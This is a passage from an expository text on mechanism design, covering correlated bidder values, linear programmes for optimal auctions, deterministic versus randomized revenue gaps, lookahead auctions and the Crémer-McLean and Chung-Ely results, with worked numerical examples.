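As Liu and colleagues note, the finite result also covers other linear goals. A seller who puts weight λ on welfare and 1 − λ on revenue should rank bidders by λv + (1 − λ)φ(v). For regular distributions this score never falls as v rises, so no ironing is necessary. With values uniform between 0 and 1, the ranking gives a second-price auction with a reserve of (1 − λ)/(2 − λ). The reserve is ½ for a seller who cares only about revenue, ⅓ for one who weights the two equally, and zero for one who cares only about welfare.

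An organiser may also want to maximise the bidders' gains, which are welfare minus revenue. Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden designed an auction for this goal in 2008. The score is then v − φ(v) = (1 − F(v))/f(v). For a value uniform on [0, 1], the score is 1 − v. This falls as v rises, so ironing replaces it everywhere with its average, ½. The best rule therefore ignores the reports and gives the item to any one bidder for free. With two bidders, their total gain averages ½, compared with ⅓ in the second-price auction.

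Meeting targets for both revenue and welfare is harder. According to Liu and colleagues, Diakonikolas and co-authors proved in 2012 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a deterministic auction can reach a given pair of revenue and welfare targets. For random mechanisms, the question can be written as a linear programme when there are two buyers with finitely many values.

### Correlated values and the linear programme

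When values are correlated, the seller can still calculate virtual values, but each bidder's virtual value depends on the rivals' reports. Suppose two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2. Both values are 1 with probability 0.4, both are 2 with probability 0.4, and each of the two cases where the values differ has probability 0.1. A bidder with value 2 has a virtual value of 2. A bidder with value 1 has a virtual value of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 against a rival with value 1, and 1 − 0.8/0.2 = −3 against a rival with value 2.

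The rule that gives the item to a bidder with the highest virtual value is monotone here, so the maximum revenue from a DSIC mechanism that satisfies participation at every profile is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5.

In general, one bidder's report can change a rival's virtual value, so choosing the highest at each profile may not be monotone, and ironing each bidder's values separately may not repair it. Dobzinski and colleagues use a linear programme instead. It chooses the numbers x_i(v) and p_i(v) to maximise

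Σ_v Pr(v) [p_1(v) + … + p_n(v)]

subject to feasibility, the DSIC inequalities, p_i(v) ≥ 0 and p_i(0, v_-i) = 0.

The programme must also cover some profiles that have probability zero, because a bidder's lie can produce one. Dobzinski and colleagues include every profile that pairs a possible list of rival values with any possible value of the remaining bidder. If n bidders have S possible profiles, there are at most n × S² of these pairings. With ten bidders, ten values each and 100 possible profiles, the programme covers at most 100,000 profiles, while the full grid has ten billion. A computer can therefore find the best random mechanism in time polynomial in S.

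The mechanism must also respond to reports that the programme leaves out. If a bidder's rivals report an impossible list, the bidder gets nothing and pays nothing. If the rivals' list is possible but the bidder's own report is not, the mechanism gives the bidder the best option for the reported value among those the programme computed against that list.

In the earlier lookahead example, the values are either (10, 4) or (6, 5). If the reports are (8, 4), bidder 1 can win for 10 or lose for nothing, so the mechanism has bidder 1 lose. Bidder 2 gets nothing because bidder 1 never has a value of 8. At most one bidder can receive an offer at a profile that the programme omits. If two bidders each faced a possible list of the others' values, every individual value would be possible and the programme would already cover the profile.

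### The best deterministic mechanism

With two bidders, the programme also yields the best deterministic mechanism. Its solution is a mixture of deterministic mechanisms, and none of them can earn more than the mixture, so each one drawn with positive probability must earn the same. The seller can solve the programme and use any one of these mechanisms.

Papadimitriou and Pierrakos had earlier found another method, which gives each possible win a weight. The weights of all wins at or above a given report add up to the most the seller can expect to collect from that bidder at a price no lower than that report. In the example with values 1 and 2, and a rival who reports 1, a win at 2 has weight 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and a win at 1 has weight 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The best auction is the set of wins with the greatest total weight in which no two conflict, and fast algorithms can find it because the graph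 of conflicts is bipartite.

Papadimitriou and Pierrakos prove that finding the best deterministic auction for three or more bidders is NP-hard, as is getting within 0.05% of its revenue. Caragiannis and colleagues strengthen this result, showing that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fraction of the best revenue above 63/64, or about 98.4%. A more complicated proof in the conference version of their paper lowers this threshold to 57/58.

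The proof of the 63/64 ratio turns a logical formula, made of clauses with three variables each, into an auction with three bidders. The aim is to make as many clauses true as possible. For each variable there is a profile at which only two bidders are worth selling to, and the choice between them makes the variable true or false. Because the allocation must be monotone, this choice limits who can win at the profiles that represent the clauses. The best auction then earns about 7 for each clause, plus 1 for each true clause. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which nearly all clauses can be true at once from those in which barely more than ⅞ can. The corresponding revenues are about 8 and 7⅞ per clause, and their ratio is 63/64.

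### How much a lottery can add

Dobzinski and colleagues' lottery earns about 0.1% more than any deterministic mechanism on a distribution over 27 value profiles. Nine form their ring, with values of 9, 10 and 11, and each has probability 4/126. The other 18 come from raising one bidder's value in a ring profile to 20, and each has probability 5/126.

Selling only to the bidder with value 20, at a price of 20, earns 18 × 5 × 20 = 1800, in units of 1/126. The seller can also make the offers in the nine-row table, at prices of 9 or 10. Each offer adds sales at two ring profiles but lowers the price the same bidder pays when their value is 20. An offer at 10 earns 13 × 10 = 130 and an offer at 9 earns 13 × 9 = 117, compared with 100 from selling to that bidder only at 20. The three offers at 10 add 30 each, and the six at 9 add 17 each.

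As before, a deterministic mechanism can make at most four of the nine offers. The rows that add 30 are three places apart, so the best choice adds 30 + 30 + 17 + 17 = 94. The lottery makes each of the nine offers half the time and adds (3 × 30 + 6 × 17)/2 = 96. The best deterministic mechanism therefore earns 1894/126 and the lottery earns 1896/126. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that these are the highest revenues possible for deterministic and random mechanisms respectively.

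The gap is much larger in the 22-profile example of Caragiannis and colleagues, where the best deterministic mechanism earns at most 13/14 (about 92.9%) as much as the best randomized one.

### Lookahead guarantees

The lookahead auction, which sells only to the highest bidder, limits the gap in the other direction. Amir Ronen proved that it earns at least half of the optimal revenue, even if values are correlated. The optimal revenue is the sum of what the highest bidder pays and what the others pay. The lookahead auction earns at least as much as the first part, because it makes the highest bidder the offer that maximises expected revenue. It also earns at least as much as the second part, because it could always sell at the second-highest value, and none of the others would pay more than that.

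Feldman and colleagues show that the lookahead auction cannot guarantee more than half the optimal revenue, even with two independent bidders. Suppose bidder 1's value is always 1, and bidder 2's is 100 with probability 0.01 and 1.01 otherwise. The seller should offer the item to bidder 2 at 100 and, if bidder 2 declines, to bidder 1 at 1, which earns 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 in expectation. The lookahead auction can sell only to bidder 2, so its expected revenue is at most 1.01.

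Feldman and colleagues improve the auction by letting the rising price jump. If it jumps from 1 to 100 and both bidders drop out, a coin toss decides who buys at 1. If bidder 2 stays, the price is 50.5. With a value of 100, bidder 2 gains 49.5 by staying and the same on average by dropping out, which gives a half chance of gaining 99. The auction now earns 0.99 + 0.505 = 1.495 in expectation. They prove that lookahead auctions with such jumps guarantee 4/7 of the optimum when values are independent, but still only half when values are correlated.

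The k-lookahead auction runs the best auction among the k highest bidders, using the other reports as information about them. It also takes less computation, because the seller solves a small programme for k bidders and doesn't need a full list of profiles, which may be impossibly long with many bidders. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that it earns at least (2k − 1)/(3k − 1) of the optimum, which is 3/5 when k is 2.

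The proof for k = 2 splits the optimal revenue into A, from the two highest bidders, and L, from everyone else. The auction earns at least A. It also earns at least L + A/3, because one of two simpler auctions, which fall back on selling at the third-highest value, earns that much. The larger of these two bounds is at least 3/5 of A + L, the optimal revenue.

With two bidders, the best random mechanism is no better than the best deterministic one, so the 2-lookahead auction can be deterministic. Its guarantee therefore implies that the best random mechanism earns at most 5/3 times as much as the best deterministic one. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2011), in *On the Approximation Ratio of k-Lookahead Auction*, improved this factor to 1 + 1/√e, or about 1.607, so the best deterministic mechanism always earns at least 62.2% of the random optimum. Their analysis of the 2-lookahead auction is tight,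 so a better limit on the gap would have to come from a different auction.

With three bidders, the best deterministic mechanism always earns at least 2/3 of the revenue of the best random mechanism. The seller can take the best random mechanism and cancel the sales to whichever bidder pays least on average, which loses at most a third of the revenue. For each report of the excluded bidder, the remaining two-bidder mechanism is a mixture of deterministic ones, at least one of which earns as much as the mixture. The worst-case share of the random optimum is at most 13/14 with three bidders, and between 62.2% and 92.9% with any number of bidders. These appear to be the best bounds known.

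As k grows, Chen and colleagues' guarantee rises toward a limit of e/(e + 1), or about 73.1%. Dobzinski and Uziely (2017), in *Revenue Loss in Shrinking Markets*, prove that this limit is exact by finding markets where excluding only the lowest bidder can lose nearly 26.9% of the revenue.

In this construction, one bidder may have a high value. The others all have values close to 1, and small differences among those values indicate what price to charge. A bidder whose report helps set this price cannot also be relied on to buy. If the first offer fails, only the lowest bidder can buy at about 1, because that bidder's value never varies and so provides no information. The loss is as large for random mechanisms as for deterministic ones.

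### Full extraction

These guarantees all assume that no truthful bidder loses money at any profile. The mechanism of Crémer and McLean collects the whole gain from trade, but it requires only that bidders break even on average, given their beliefs about their rivals.

In the example with values 1 and 2, the highest value averages 1.6, so the auction that earns 1.5 falls 0.1 short of the full gains from trade. In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 1 never gains anything. A bidder with value 2 gains 1 when the rival's value is 1, which happens with probability 0.2, so they gain 0.2 on average. The seller wants to take this 0.2 without driving away bidders with value 1, but she cannot observe the bidders' values.

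She can do so with a bet on the rival's report. Let each bidder pay a if the rival reports 1 and b if the rival reports 2. A bidder with value 1 believes that the rival's value is 1 with probability 0.8, and a bidder with value 2 gives this a probability of 0.2. The bet should cost the first bidder nothing on average and the second 0.2:

0.8a + 0.2b = 0 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2.

The solution is a = −1/15 and b = 4/15. The auction earns 1.4 and the bets add 0.2, so the seller collects the whole surplus of 1.6.

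As with the earlier side bet, truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy. Dobzinski and Uziely point out that the Crémer–McLean mechanism can be truthful in dominant strategies, not just BIC. But it violates the participation constraint at some profiles, since a bidder with value 1 whose rival has value 2 gets nothing and pays 4/15.

The seller needs larger bets when the correlation is weaker. If bidders have equal values with probability 0.52 instead of 0.8, the seller must pay a bidder 5.76 when the rival reports 1 and charge 6.24 when the rival reports 2. A bidder with value 1 may then lose the auction and owe more than six times their value for the item. If values are independent, the two types have the same beliefs and the equations have no solution. With more possible values, the beliefs at different values must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the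 others. Most correlated distributions satisfy this condition.

Papadimitriou and Pierrakos report the criticism that such an auction is impractical, especially where bidders can easily withdraw after seeing the result. Albert, Conitzer and Stone (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Unknown Correlated Distributions*, emphasise another problem, which is that the seller and the bidders must assign the same probabilities. If a bidder with value 1 thinks the rival's value is 1 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, that bidder expects to lose 1/30 on the first bet and stays away.

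### The case for dominant strategies

Chung and Ely use this dependence on beliefs to argue for DSIC mechanisms. Their seller trusts her own estimate of how likely each profile of values is, but does not know what the bidders believe about each other. She judges a mechanism by the revenue it earns under the bidder beliefs that are worst for her. A DSIC mechanism in which bidders are willing to participate at every profile earns the same revenue whatever they believe, which is 1.5 in the example.

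To guarantee more, another mechanism would have to earn more than 1.5 under every possible set of beliefs, so it is enough to find one set under which no mechanism does. Suppose a bidder with value v has the same belief about the rival's value as the seller would have if she knew only that this bidder's value was at least v. A bidder with value 1 then thinks the rival's two possible values are equally likely, and a bidder with value 2 thinks the rival's value is 2 with probability 0.8.

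Let x(v, w) and p(v, w) be bidder 1's winning probability and payment when bidder 1 reports v and bidder 2 reports w. A bidder with value 1 takes part only if

½[x(1, 1) − p(1, 1)] + ½[x(1, 2) − p(1, 2)] ≥ 0,

and a bidder with value 2 does not claim to have value 1 only if

0.2[2x(2, 1) − p(2, 1)] + 0.8[2x(2, 2) − p(2, 2)] ≥ 0.2[2x(1, 1) − p(1, 1)] + 0.8[2x(1, 2) − p(1, 2)].

Add half of the second inequality to the first. The payments then appear with the seller's own probabilities as weights, so bidder 1's expected payment is at most

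0.3x(1, 1) − 0.3x(1, 2) + 0.2x(2, 1) + 0.8x(2, 2).

The coefficients are the virtual values from the example multiplied by the probabilities of the profiles. The same bound holds for bidder 2, and because there is only one item, the two bounds add up to at most 1.5. So no mechanism earns more than 1.5 under these beliefs, even if its participation constraints hold only on average.

Chung and Ely prove the general result under a regularity condition on the distribution of values. The bound always equals the expected highest virtual value, counting negative ones as zero, but a DSIC mechanism can reach it only if the rule that picks the highest virtual value at each profile is monotone. If the rule isn't monotone, the best DSIC mechanism may earn less than the bound, and we can no longer conclude from this argument that it offers the best guarantee.

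The seller need not be as pessimistic as the worst-case rule suggests. If she expected the bidders to hold exactly these beliefs, she would also choose the DSIC auction. But these beliefs conflict with her own estimate, which implies that a bidder with value 1 faces a rival with value 1 with probability 4/5. If she is confident that the bidders share her estimate and will accept the bets, she can earn 1.6.
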